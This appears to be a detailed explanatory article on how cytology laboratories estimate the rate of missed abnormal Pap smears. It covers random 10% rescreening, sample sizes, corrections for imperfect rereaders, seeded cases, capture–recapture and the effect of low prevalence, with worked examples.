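If the small laboratory finds nothing in 500 readings, its missed share is probably below 0.86%, or 43 of its 5,000 cleared slides. If it recognised 100 abnormal slides that year, its miss rate could be anything from 0% to 30%. A report of "no errors found" would be true, but readers could barely use it to tell an excellent laboratory from a dangerous one.

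The number of readings needed rises in proportion to the rarity of missed cases:

| Missed share of cleared cases | Readings for a 50% chance of finding one (70% sensitivity) | Readings for a 95% chance (perfect reader) | Readings for a 95% chance (70% sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 198 | 598 | 855 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 2,995 | 4,279 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,902 | 29,956 | 42,795 |

The last two columns also show how many readings, with no missed cases found, are needed to conclude with 95% confidence that the missed share is below the figure in the first column.

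Veterinary scientists use these calculations to judge how much they can trust surveys that find no infections. *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* applies both formulas to 1,248 stored samples from animals in Thailand. Testing that many samples gives a 99.8% chance of at least one positive if one animal in 200 carries the virus, but only 71% if one in 1,000 does. If all the samples were negative, the rule of three would put the upper limit on prevalence at 0.24%.

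Smaller programmes can easily miss a disease that is present. *A descriptive study of the prevalence of atypical and classical scrapie* gives figures for Estonia and Lithuania, which had tested few sheep for atypical scrapie, a brain disease. Across 20 European countries, about 0.65 tests per 1,000 were positive. If the disease were as common in Estonia and Lithuania, the country with 1,933 tests would have a 30% chance of finding no cases even if its programme detected every infected animal it tested, and a 53% chance if it detected only half. For the country with 4,092 tests, the chances would be 7% and 26%.

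The formula understates the chance of finding a missed case when the sample is a large part of everything cleared, because it assumes the same slide can be drawn twice. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* gives the exact calculation for consignments of animals, allowing for imperfect tests. If three salamanders in a consignment of 100 are infected, testing 50 with a perfect test has an 88% chance of finding at least one, while the simpler formula gives 78%. For a 10% sample of Pap smears, the difference is too small to matter.

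### Why one percentage does not suit every laboratory

If laboratories with the same miss rate each rescreen 10% of their cleared cases, they catch the same fraction of their missed cases, but larger laboratories can estimate their miss rates much more precisely. In this table, 0.5% of cleared slides are missed cases and reader sensitivity is 70%. The intervals are for laboratories that find 2, 35 or 350 missed cases, the whole numbers closest to the expected counts.

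| Cleared slides | Missed cases | Slides reread | Expected number found | 95% interval for missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 1.75 | 3 to 103 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 35 | 350 to 700 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 350 | 4,500 to 5,550 |

The largest laboratory could reread 1% of its slides and estimate its miss rate as precisely as the middle one does. If it only wants a single figure for the whole laboratory, most of its 100,000 readings add more precision than it is likely to need. The smallest would have to reread 855 slides, or 17%, for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case. It could not match the middle laboratory's precision in a single year, because that would take 10,000 readings and it has only 5,000 slides.

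Factory inspections that sample a fixed percentage of each batch have the same weakness. If inspectors reject any batch whose sample contains a defect, a large batch is much more likely to fail than a small one with the same proportion of defects.

The federal surveys described earlier use a better kind of rule, which combines a percentage with a minimum number of specimens. But their minimum of 100 is far too low to measure the rate of missed cases, since the upper limit on that rate is still about 3% when 100 cleared slides contain no missed cases. CDC does not recommend a sample size for estimating a laboratory's miss rate after a regulatory closure, and advises public health officials to consult statisticians and pathologists.

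#### Single screeners

Large laboratories have the same problem as small ones when they evaluate individual staff, as US regulations require. Suppose a screener clears 6,000 slides in six months, the longest a supervisor may wait before reassessing the person's slide limit, and the laboratory rereads 600 of them. The rereading should find an average of 2.1 missed cases for an ordinary screener, whose missed share is 0.5%, and 4.2 for one who misses twice as many. But the ordinary screener has a 16% chance of four or more, and the worse one has a 21% chance of two or fewer. A supervisor who relied on these counts would often cut the wrong person's workload.

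Gill describes a laboratory that reported no screening errors by 33 of its 65 cytotechnologists over three months, "among 200,000 Pap tests rescreened", and suggests that such results can be self-delusional. The 200,000 is probably the number of slides the staff screened. At the legal limit of 100 slides a day each, 65 people could screen only about 410,000 in a quarter, so a 10% sample would be at most about 41,000. If the laboratory rescreened a tenth of 200,000 slides, that was about 308 per person. An excellent screener, with a missed share of 0.13%, would then have at least a 67% chance of a clean record. A screener with a missed share of 0.5%, the level at which CDC suggests an investigation, would have at least a 21% chance. The laboratory should therefore expect many clean records whether or not its staff are good.

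Gill also says that laboratories don't know how to compare one cytotechnologist's results with the whole laboratory's and can therefore discipline people unfairly. Gill recommends the chi-square test, which measures whether a difference is larger than chance would usually produce. It is unreliable when the expected number of errors is below about five, as it usually is here, so an exact calculation is safer. If rereaders find missed cases on 0.3% of slides across the laboratory, each of the 65 would average 0.9 missed cases in 308 readings, with about a 6% chance of three or more. Even if all 65 were equally good, about four would have three or more by chance.

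A laboratory can learn more about individuals by adding up their results over a longer period, or by rereading more slides from anyone whose first results look worrying. The extra slides should also be drawn at random, and the laboratory should judge the person on those alone. The first results may have looked worrying partly by chance, so including them could make the person's performance seem worse than it is.

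### How long a fall in quality goes unnoticed

The sampling rate also determines how quickly a laboratory notices that something has gone wrong. Suppose a laboratory clears 2,000 slides a week and misses almost nothing. Then a fault in its staining causes screeners to miss abnormal cells, so that one cleared slide in 200 is now a missed case. The average time until rereaders find the first one is

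average delay = 1 ÷ (slides reread per week × missed share × reader sensitivity)

The laboratory has a 95% chance of finding one within three times this delay, for the same reason that 3 appears in the rule of three. Reader sensitivity in this table is again 70%:

| Slides cleared per week | Sampling rate | Slides reread per week | Average delay | 95% chance of a find within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
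| 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 1.4 weeks | 4.3 weeks |
| 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 14 weeks | 43 weeks |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 29 weeks | 86 weeks |
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 2.9 weeks | 8.6 weeks |

At 10%, the small laboratory could go more than a year and a half without noticing the fault, but it would miss far fewer cases per week than the large one. With a 10% sample, rereaders have a 7% chance of finding each missed case. A laboratory will therefore miss about 14 cases, on average, by the time it finds one (1 ÷ 0.07), and with bad luck a little over 40. With a 1% sample, the average is 143. This is a good argument for a fixed percentage, since it limits the number of women harmed before the first warning, whatever the laboratory's size.

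A single missed case is a useful warning only if missed cases are normally very rare. In most laboratories, rereaders find some all the time, so the laboratory has to notice a rise in the number. Suppose the missed share in the large laboratory doubles from 0.5% to 1%, raising the expected number found in a four-week period from 2.8 to 5.6. If the laboratory investigates whenever it finds seven or more in a period, it will have a false alarm about once in 41 periods. After the doubling, it has a 33% chance of an alarm in each period, so it will take about three periods, or 12 weeks, to notice. In a laboratory a tenth as large, the expected number would rise from 0.28 to 0.56. If that laboratory investigated whenever it found two or more, it would have false alarms slightly more often and still take about nine periods to notice the change.

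Laboratories can shorten the delay by sampling more heavily from slides that are more likely to be missed cases, if they record each slide's sampling probability. They can also draw a separate sample after any change in staff, stain or equipment. A laboratory that expects problems in a given month can reread 30% of its slides that month and 10% afterwards.

### The case for and against 10%

Neither the 1988 law nor the arithmetic above singles out 10%. Critics say the figure is arbitrary and that rescreening 10% of cases finds few of the missed ones. *Rapid rescreening of cervical smears by cytopathologists* (2004), from a hospital screening programme in India, reports the complaint that 10% rescreening "is not scientifically based". It favours a quick look at every negative slide, which found 498 additional lesions in 12,374 smears. This 4% yield is unusually high, so the result may not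 apply to laboratories with better first screening.

The best-known case for random rescreening comes from Krieger and Naryshkin (1994). Their paper's title, as cited by CDC, describes the method as "practical and effective" for large and small laboratories. The figures in CDC's review support this much better for large laboratories than for small ones. Krieger and Naryshkin had random samples of more than a million slides from 15 years at an independent laboratory. Rereaders found missed cases on about 0.3% to 0.7% of the slides, and the miss rate was between 4% and 11%. Each year, the laboratory reread an average of about 67,000 slides and would have found at least 200 missed cases. With that many, chance moves a yearly estimate by only about 14% of its value in either direction. A change from 4% to 11% must therefore mean that the screening, the rereading or the mix of slides had changed,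 and the laboratory could investigate which.

Krieger and Naryshkin's other results come from a community hospital, where the miss rate in quarterly samples ranged from 0% to 17%. Chance alone could produce that range. Suppose a hospital recognises 100 abnormal slides a quarter, clears 1,500 and rereads 150 of those. If rereaders find one missed case, the hospital estimates that it missed ten, for a miss rate of 10/110, or 9%. If they find two, the estimate is 20/120, or 17%, and if they find none, it is 0%. With a constant true miss rate of 7% and perfect rereaders, the hospital would estimate 0% in about 47% of quarters, 9% in 35% and 17% in 13%. Its staff might mistake this variation for real improvement or decline.

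The study by Tabbara and Sidawy (1996), which had a suspiciously low miss rate of 1.6%, evaluated the 10% rule. Rescreening 2,124 slides found only about four missed cases. At 4.8 minutes per slide, that is about 170 hours of reading, or more than 40 hours for each missed case. Critics can argue that this is too much work for so few cases. With only four cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.4% to 4%. Even the upper end is below the minimum that CDC considers achievable, so the low rate is more likely due to oversights by the second reader than to luck. CDC identifies that reader as a cytopathology fellow (a pathologist in specialist training).

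*Weekly rescreening of 10% of the total cervical Papanicolaou smears* takes a more favourable view of a similar yield, concluding that the scheme is worthwhile. Over nine months, the laboratory rescreened 3,097 of 31,914 slides, and the second reading disagreed with the first on 29. Seven of these were errors in the original report. If all seven were missed cases, there were about 72 missed cases among all the slides, with a range from 29 to 149. The laboratory rescreened about 80 slides a week and found an original error roughly every five or six weeks. That might be often enough to remind staff that someone was checking, but it is too few errors to show whether their work was improving.

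Pooling can solve the small laboratory's problem, at least for a country as a whole. *False-Negative Rate of Papanicolaou Testing* reports on a programme run by the Thai Society of Cytology, in which 124 laboratories in 76 provinces reread 10% of their negative slides between 2010 and 2014. Of 330,075 smears, 1.82% were unsatisfactory and 0.63%, or about 2,080, were abnormal. That is enough abnormal slides to make random sampling error very small. The average miss rate for low-grade lesions or worse was 13.8%.

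The programme also found that about 6,000 slides that laboratories had reported as negative were too poor to judge, almost three times the number with abnormal cells. A count of missed lesions would have left these out. The women whose slides these were needed a new smear, but a negative report gave them no reason to have one.

The figures are much less informative for an individual Thai laboratory. Each laboratory averages about 530 rereadings and between three and four abnormal slides a year. More than half of the abnormal slides had only cells of uncertain significance, so a typical laboratory would find one or two definite or more serious abnormalities a year. In addition to these numbers, the society used visits and education to help laboratories improve.

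Results improved significantly in 2012–2014, after the organisers dealt with serious logistical problems in the first two years. Screeners may have become more accurate, but the programme had no comparison group and the organisers had changed how it worked, so some of the improvement may be due to differences in which slides the laboratories drew or how they reread them.

Experts have had trouble settling the dispute partly because they judge the methods by different standards. *Quality assurance/control issues* (Krieger, McGoogan and colleagues, 1998) summarises the work of an international task force whose members easily agreed on definitions and on which methods laboratories were using, but could not agree on how to assess those methods. They also found little consistency in the outcomes that studies measured.

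### What rereading costs

Rereading adds to the cost of a Pap test, and a higher price may keep some women from being screened. *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992) modelled this trade-off for the US regulations as a whole, including proficiency tests and remedial training. It combined an existing simulation of how cervical cancer develops with a new model of how many women would go without a Pap test if the price rose.

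If price had no effect on access, reducing the miss rate from 15% to 5% would prevent 66 invasive cancers per 100,000 women at average risk. Under moderate assumptions about price, the regulations would prevent only 11, because more expensive tests would reduce access. The result depends heavily on how much accuracy improves and how much prices rise. Within the range of published predictions, the regulations could greatly reduce or greatly increase the number of cancers, especially among high-risk and uninsured women.

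The assumed fall in the miss rate is very optimistic, because 5% is the lowest rate CDC considers achievable. If the benefit is proportional to the improvement, the miss rate would have to fall from 15% to below about 7% just to make up for the women who stopped being tested. Rescreening a 10% sample with 70% reader sensitivity catches 7% of missed cases, which would reduce a 15% miss rate only to about 14%. Under the same assumption of proportionality, that would prevent about seven cancers per 100,000 women, not counting any effect of price.

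But random rescreening probably accounts for only a small part of the added cost. The researcher O'Leary puts the cost of manual rescreening at about $3 per slide in Relias Media's *Rescreening Pap smears ineffective, study says*. At that price, rereading a tenth of all cleared slides would add about 30 cents to each negative test. In the example of 100,000 cleared slides, it would cost $30,000 and catch 35 missed cases, or about $860 per missed case caught.

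PAPNET cost about $50 per slide, according to O'Leary, and found one more abnormal smear in every 913 slides, or over $45,000 for each extra find. This result somewhat understates how many abnormal smears PAPNET can find, because staff had already reread the slides by hand and removed the missed cases they recognised. Even so, running every negative slide through PAPNET would have added far more to the price of a Pap test than rereading a random tenth.

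The 1992 modelling paper called for the government to delay the regulations until there was better information on the actual miss rate of the Pap test. Random rescreening could provide this information, and a temporary programme would be enough for a first estimate. At $3 per slide, 27,000 readings pooled from many laboratories would cost about $81,000 and could establish the average missed share to within about a fifth, if the researchers also knew how many abnormal slides the rereaders overlooked.

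## Correcting for second readers who also miss cases

A laboratory that rereads its slides badly will find few of the cases it missed. Gill told the US government's advisers on laboratory rules in 2012, "The worse the rescreening, the better the screening appears to be." Gill added that laboratories have little incentive to reread well. Every error they find makes their own figures worse.

Careless rereading is also hard to notice because nearly all the slides are normal. In CDC's example, a rereader who approved all 980 cleared slides without looking would judge 975 of them correctly. Gill calls such a result a "false true negative," meaning the reader is right only because the slide has nothing abnormal to miss.

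Gill lists three combinations of first-screen and rereader sensitivity that all produce an apparent miss rate of about 5%. This table works them out for a laboratory that receives 100 abnormal slides and rereads everything it clears:

| First screen's sensitivity | Reader sensitivity at rescreening | Missed at first | Found by rereading | Apparent miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
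| 90% | 50% | 10 | 5 | 5/95 = 5.3% | 10% |
| 80% | 25% | 20 | 5 | 5/85 = 5.9% | 20% |
| 70% | 12.5% | 30 | 3.75 | 3.75/73.75 = 5.1% | 30% |

The worst laboratory misses three times as many cases as the best, yet its apparent miss rate is slightly lower. All three apparent rates are close to the 5% that CDC treats as the lowest achievable, a benchmark Gill considers "potentially dangerously misleading". If the 5% comes from rereading without correction, and the rereaders recognised half of the missed cases, the true minimum is nearer 10%.

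### The corrected estimate

A laboratory can correct for imperfect rereaders with the calculation used earlier:

estimated missed cases = missed cases found ÷ (sampling rate × reader sensitivity)

The result depends heavily on reader sensitivity. Suppose again that a laboratory recognises 2,000 abnormal slides at the first reading, rereads a random 10% of those it cleared and finds 35 missed cases:

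| Reader sensitivity | Estimated missed cases | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 350 | 15% |
| 70% | 500 | 20% |
| 50% | 700 | 26% |
| 27% | 1,296 | 39% |

A published miss rate can be corrected in the same way. If m is the uncorrected rate and s is reader sensitivity,

corrected miss rate = m ÷ (m + s × (1 − m))

Tabbara and Sidawy's miss rate of 1.6% is suspiciously low and may need correcting. If their second reader recognised only 31% of the missed cases, the true rate was about 5%.

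Wrong finds need attention too, because the correction multiplies them along with the real ones. Suppose the rereaders also call one normal slide in 500 abnormal. Among 10,000 slides, they would add about 20 false alarms to the 35 real finds, and at 70% sensitivity the estimate would rise from 500 missed cases to 786. A laboratory that knows its rereaders' false alarm rate can allow for it:

missed share = (share called abnormal − false alarm rate) ÷ (reader sensitivity − false alarm rate)

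When missed cases are this rare, a small error in the false alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the laboratory thought the rate was 0.3% instead of 0.2%, it would estimate about 360 missed cases instead of 500. It is safer to have a pathologist confirm each apparent missed case before counting it.

### How much rereaders miss

Gill suggests that a laboratory use its first screeners' sensitivity in the correction, but warns that rereaders are probably less sensitive. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, found that rereaders were much less sensitive. They compared manual rereading with the machine's results on 25,124 slides from the clinical trial of AutoPap as a first screener.

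Manual rereading missed 73% of the abnormal slides when cells of uncertain significance counted as abnormal, more than three times the miss rate of the first screening. The first screeners therefore recognised over 75% of abnormal slides, and the rereaders 27%. In the example above, a laboratory would estimate 467 missed cases if it assumed that rereaders recognise 75% of abnormal cases, and 1,296 if it assumed 27%.

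The rereaders found 11 missed cases. Rescreening with AutoPap found 80 and missed 34% of the abnormal slides. The two miss rates imply that there were about 41 abnormal slides for the rereaders to find and about 121 for AutoPap. AutoPap therefore found more cases both because it detected a larger share of the abnormal slides and because there were more of them to find.

The 27% is imprecise because it is based on only about 41 abnormal slides. The 95% interval runs from about 15% to 43%, which would put the laboratory in the example at between 810 and 2,300 missed cases. Manual rereading missed every low-grade lesion, though there were few of them. A laboratory cannot correct for this, because a count of zero is still zero after division.

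Renshaw and colleagues conclude that laboratories cannot use routine manual rereading to calculate the miss rate of their first screening. That is right for a laboratory that doesn't know its rereaders' sensitivity, and using a figure from the trial instead would be risky. But a laboratory can do the calculation if it has a good measurement of its own rereaders' sensitivity.

The low sensitivity of rereading explains much of a discrepancy that Renshaw and colleagues describe in their later Montreal study. Most US laboratories that rely on rereading report that their first screening recognises well over 95% of abnormal slides. Large blinded studies, in which different people read the same slides without seeing each other's results, found about 80%. If screeners recognise 80% of abnormal slides and rereaders recognise 27% of those missed, a laboratory would calculate a sensitivity of about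 94%. It would calculate 95% if rereaders recognised only 21%.

### Seeding known cases

A laboratory can measure rereaders' sensitivity by placing slides known to be abnormal among those awaiting rereading, without telling the rereaders which they are. If they recognise 35 of 50 seeded cases, their sensitivity is about 70%. At least two laboratories in Wales tested their quick rereading this way, according to *Technological advances*.

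In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe describe adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital over nine months. They gave the images invented names, record numbers and histories, and blocked them from official reporting. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report. All 14 had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a seeded case. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers.

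Fifty cases give only a rough estimate of how often second readers catch a missed case. If they catch 35 of the 50, the 95% interval for their detection rate runs from about 55% to 82%. A laboratory that finds 35 missed cases in a 10% sample would then estimate a total of between about 430 and 640, before allowing for sampling error in the 10% sample.

A bigger worry is that seeded cases may be easier to spot than the cases screeners miss. Laboratories know a slide is abnormal only because somebody noticed the abnormality, so a collection of known abnormal slides will contain too many obvious ones. Suppose rereaders recognise 90% of the seeded slides but only 45% of the abnormal slides that the first screener missed. The laboratory would divide the number of missed cases the rereaders found by 0.90, and its estimate would be half the true number.

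Evans and colleagues dealt with this by including some mammograms that radiologists had called negative one or two years before screening detected the cancer. A radiologist who knew about the later diagnosis judged that the cancer was already visible in them. A Pap laboratory could likewise seed abnormal slides that its own staff had missed. It should prefer misses discovered by means other than rereading, since those that rereaders find are again the easier ones. It must also make sure that faded stain or old ink marks don't reveal which slides were seeded.

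### Comparing the finds of two readers

A laboratory can do without known cases if two people independently reread the same sample. Suppose reader A finds 35 abnormal slides and reader B finds 30, with 21 slides in common:

| | B found it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found it | 21 | 14 | 35 |
| A missed it | 9 | 6 (estimated) | 15 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

A found 21 of B's 30 slides, or 70%. If A is equally likely to recognise the slides that B missed, A's 35 finds are 70% of all the abnormal slides, so there are 50. By the same reasoning, B recognises 21 of A's 35, or 60%. In general,

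cases missed by both = (found only by A × found only by B) ÷ found by both

which here is 14 × 9 ÷ 21 = 6. If the sample was a random 10%, the laboratory missed about 500 cases altogether.

This method is called capture–recapture because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many events no register recorded. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* applies the formula to deaths, using official records and church records as the two sources. Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, adapt it to screening programmes that establish the true diagnosis only for people who test positive.

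Small laboratories will struggle to use the formula. If A finds two abnormal slides and B finds only one, which A missed, the formula divides by zero.

The quick look before the main screening in Montreal is a less laborious form of the same method. Renshaw and colleagues measured the quick look's sensitivity as described earlier, then divided the main screening's apparent miss rate by it. This shortcut is close enough when the correction is small. But in the last of Gill's combinations, where the rereader recognises one missed case in eight, it would give 8 × 5.1%, or 41%, when the true miss rate is 30%.

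The Montreal researchers applied the same laboratory-wide correction to every cytotechnologist and found individual sensitivities from 64% to 100%. Chance must account for part of that spread, because the least active cytotechnologist handled only 281 smears, of which about nine would have been abnormal at the laboratory's average rate.

They also looked for an indicator that would make a second reading unnecessary. The obvious candidate is the share of slides each person calls abnormal, since someone who misses many lesions should report fewer. In the first eight months, when the laboratory recognised 85% of abnormal slides, the correlation between this share and individual sensitivity was 0.83 (1 would be perfect). In the next eight, when the laboratory recognised 88%, it fell to 0.28. So the indicator may identify poor screeners in a weak laboratory, but it is of little use when all the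 staff are fairly good.

### Errors that readers share

The overlap method assumes that one reader's success with a slide doesn't make the other's more likely. Keeping the readers apart is not enough to ensure this, because some slides are hard for everybody. Suppose half of 50 abnormal slides are easy and half are hard, and each reader recognises 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones:

| | Easy slides | Hard slides | All slides |
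|---|---|---|---|
| Found by both readers | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Found only by A | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Found only by B | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Missed by both | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

For all slides together, the formula gives 8 × 8 ÷ 17, or about 4 missed by both, but the true number is 17. The laboratory would conclude that the sample contains 37 abnormal slides instead of 50, and that each reader recognises 68% of them instead of 50%. The estimate of 37 is still closer to the true total than one reader's uncorrected count of 25.

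The formula is exactly right within each column, so a laboratory that could sort its finds by difficulty would avoid the error. This may not help much in practice, because the estimate for hard slides in this example depends on a single slide that both readers found.

Readers can share errors for other reasons, such as having the same training. If both look only at the 22 fields that a machine selected, they will both miss any abnormal cells elsewhere, and their close agreement will make the measured sensitivity misleadingly high.

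The same problem arises with official registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting it to the other sources. Cases in one source are then more likely to be in another, so researchers underestimate the total. The opposite error is also possible. If one reader concentrated on the edges of each slide and the other on the middle, they would find few of the same cases, and the formula would overestimate the number missed.

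With only two sources, researchers cannot test directly whether the sources are independent, as *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes, but a third reader makes a test possible. In the example, a third reader with the same abilities would find 25 slides. Of these, A and B would both have found 13, each would have found four that the other missed, and both would have missed four. The formula predicts that both would have missed only about one (4 × 4 ÷ 13), and the difference reveals the shared errors. Together, the three readers would find 37 abnormal slides, which equals the two-reader estimate of the total.

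Even with more data, no calculation fully solves the problem. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* tested five versions of the method on simulated disease records, and none was unbiased in all eight scenarios. In the most complex scenario, versions that allowed one detection to affect the chance of another came within 20–30% of the true total.

Data from breast screening in Norway, where two radiologists read every mammogram independently, suggest how large the error can be. *Screening-detected breast cancers* reports that screening found 5,611 cancers, of which both readers had flagged 4,285 and only one had flagged 1,326. The formula gives at most about 103 cancers missed by both (663 × 663 ÷ 4,285), which assumes that each reader alone flagged half of the 1,326. Yet about 1,800 women in the programme had cancer diagnosed between screenings. In only 117 of these cases, one reader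 had flagged the mammogram and the two had then agreed to dismiss it. Many of the other cancers had probably grown since the mammogram or were invisible on it. But if even a tenth of them were visible, the two readers jointly missed more cancers than the formula predicts.

Rereaders also do badly partly because they tend to miss the same slides as the first screener. Suppose the first screener has the same abilities as A and B. Of the 50 abnormal slides, the first screener recognises 20 easy and five hard ones, leaving five easy and 20 hard ones for the rereader. An equally skilled rereader then recognises four of each, or eight out of 25. The rereader's sensitivity is 50% for abnormal slides in general but only 32% for those the first screener missed.

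A quick look before the main screening can therefore also give too favourable a result. In the example, the person taking the quick look would recognise 17 of the 25 slides that the main screening caught (68%), but only eight of the 25 that it missed. Dividing eight by 0.68 gives about 12 missed cases, less than half the true number. The sensitivities of 85% and 88% in Montreal may be too high for this reason, though they are probably closer to the truth than figures from uncorrected rereading.

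### Checking rereaders against a more exact test

A laboratory can also compare its rereaders with a better test. In Amaral's Brazilian study, pathologists also read the random sample, and the rereader had recognised six of the 12 missed cases in the sample, a sensitivity of 50%. Correcting for this doubles the earlier estimate from 63 missed cases to 126. This is higher than the true number, 84, because the sample happened to contain more missed cases than expected.

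This approach assumes that the better test is right. *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* discusses this limitation for quick second looks, which depend on the reviewer's expertise and subjective reading of the cells and which nobody checks against tissue. It still describes them as a reasonable early warning about individual screeners where reviewers must pass a robust certification. A panel of pathologists is more reliable than one reviewer, but its members can still make the same mistakes.

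A biopsy provides stronger evidence, but it can reveal a lesion whose cells never reached the slide, which no rereader could have recognised. If a laboratory counts such cases against its rereaders, it will underestimate their sensitivity and overestimate the number of abnormal slides its staff overlooked. Before counting a case as missed, the laboratory should have experts check whether the slide contains abnormal cells.

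Women whose slides both readers called normal usually have no biopsy, as in the MAVARIC trial, so the rereaders appear more sensitive than they are. To avoid this, doctors would have to examine a random share of these women too, as in the German study.

### The effect of rarity

Experts, too, miss a larger share of abnormal cases when those cases are rare. Cytologists in Boston and South Wales judged photographs of cells when half of the images showed abnormalities and when only 2% or 5% did. The Boston group missed 17% of abnormalities when they were common and 30% when they were rare. In South Wales, where the cytologists also had to mark what looked abnormal, the share missed rose from 27% to 42%. The two groups saw different images, so the difference between their results means little.

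The seeded mammograms allowed a similar comparison under working conditions. Nine months after the seeding ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 test cases, half of which had cancer, in one session. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in ordinary work, where about 1% of cases had cancer. All six recognised seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic.

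The radiologists knew the session was an experiment, so rarity was not the only difference between it and the clinic. But Evans and colleagues argue that people should, if anything, take more care with patients they believe are real. The radiologists also raised somewhat fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% against 27%), though this difference could be due to chance. The difference fits the usual explanation that people who expect few abnormalities require stronger evidence before they call something abnormal, and stop searching sooner. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites evidence that detection is also lower at lower prevalence for blood clots in the lungs and wrist fractures.

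Less experienced readers may react differently. In *Hip fracture or not*, specialists became more cautious about reporting a fracture on X-rays when fractures were rare, while dentists and doctors from other fields became more likely to report one. US law requires experienced rereaders for Pap smears, so the specialists' pattern probably applies to them.

A laboratory shouldn't measure reader sensitivity with a test set full of abnormal slides. Suppose its rereaders recognise 88% of cases in such a test but 70% in ordinary work, as the radiologists did. If they found 35 missed cases in a 10% sample, using the test-set figure would give an estimate of about 400 missed cases in total instead of 500. Cases seeded into ordinary work have to be rare. The 50 cancers seeded at the hospital raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, which Evans and colleagues considered too small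 a change to affect the radiologists.

That judgement also limits what we can conclude from the experiments about how rereaders compare with first screeners. The experiments mostly compared a prevalence of 50% with one of a few per cent, and by that standard abnormal slides are rare at both readings. Rarity may make rereaders do worse than first screeners, but the experiments don't establish by how much.

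Attempts to counteract the effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was interrupting the ordinary search with bursts in which targets were common and searchers were told whether they were right. It also increased false alarms, but that may be acceptable in rescreening because a pathologist confirms the findings anyway. A laboratory could begin each session with a short practice set, provided it measures sensitivity under the same routine.

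### What counts as a miss

The miss rate also depends on whether a laboratory counts cells of uncertain significance. According to CDC, laboratories often include them in their own reviews, but outside evaluators should count only low-grade lesions or worse.

These are the main results in CDC's review from random samples or from smears reread in the order they arrived:

| Laboratory | Cleared smears reread | Least serious finding counted as a miss | Missed share | Miss rate |
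|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two university medical centres | 19,474 consecutive | Low-grade lesion | 2.0% | 30% |
| University laboratory, high-risk patients | 435 consecutive | Low-grade lesion | 0.7% | 9.4% |
| Same laboratory | Same 435 | Uncertain cells | 3.4% | 25% |
| University laboratory | 2,124 random | Uncertain cells | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| State laboratory | One year's random sample | Uncertain cells | 0.7% | 9.0–11.7% |
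| Independent laboratory | Over 1 million random | Uncertain cells | 0.3–0.7% | 4–11% |

In the laboratory with high-risk patients, the miss rate depends on whether uncertain cells count as abnormal. Without them, the laboratory's percentages are consistent with three missed lesions and 29 that the first screeners recognised, a miss rate of 3/32 (about 9%). Including them raises the misses to 15 and the recognised cases to 45, so the miss rate becomes 15/60 (25%). Screeners overlook borderline cells more easily than definite lesions, and rereaders disagree more about whether borderline cells are abnormal.

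The effect is as strong in a much larger sample. Rowe, Marshall and Bentz (2002), in *One hundred percent thorough quality control rescreening of liquid‐based monolayers*, report on a laboratory that fully reread 47,247 cleared slides over two years. The rereaders found 804 abnormal slides that the first screeners had missed. The first screeners had recognised 5,368, so they missed 13% of the known abnormal slides. Of the 804, 678 had only cells of uncertain significance, 116 had low-grade lesions and ten had high-grade lesions. The laboratory had therefore missed about 17 slides per thousand cleared if every abnormality counts, fewer than three per thousand if only low-grade and high-grade lesions count, and about one in 4,700 if only high-grade lesions count.

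Rereading every slide removes sampling error, but the rereaders still miss cases. If the rereaders in Rowe's laboratory recognised half of the missed cases, the true miss rate was 23%. If they recognised only 27%, as the rereaders in the AutoPap trial did on the broader definition of an abnormal slide, it was 36%. The AutoPap rereaders recognised none of the abnormal slides on the stricter definition, so a laboratory also has to measure reader sensitivity with the same definition it uses for misses.

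Published rates range from under 1% to 93%. The highest come from small groups of women who later had serious disease. In one such group, rereaders called 16 of 17 smears abnormal. Without these groups and the mislabelled missed shares, the rates from random and consecutive samples still range from 1.6% to 30%.

The definition of a miss cannot explain that remaining gap, because the two university medical centres had the highest rate despite using the stricter definition. Their screeners may have missed a larger share of cases, or their rereaders may have recognised more of the misses. A laboratory with the same true miss rate of 30% would have reported 9%, like the state laboratory, if its rereaders had recognised only 23% of the missed cases.

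## What to do when a missed case is found

When a rereader finds abnormal cells on a cleared slide, the laboratory should first make sure the woman gets the care she needs. It then has to find out whether the miss was an isolated error or one of many. The investigation can begin with a closer look at that slide and expand only if the results are worrying. In the worst case, people go back to reading every slide.

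### Correcting and confirming the result

US laboratories can easily correct a miss found in the 10% sample because they have not yet reported the result. If the laboratory has already sent the report, it has to contact the woman's doctor, who, according to the CDC, must tell her and arrange further tests. Neither the laboratory nor the doctor should wait to find out why the case was missed.

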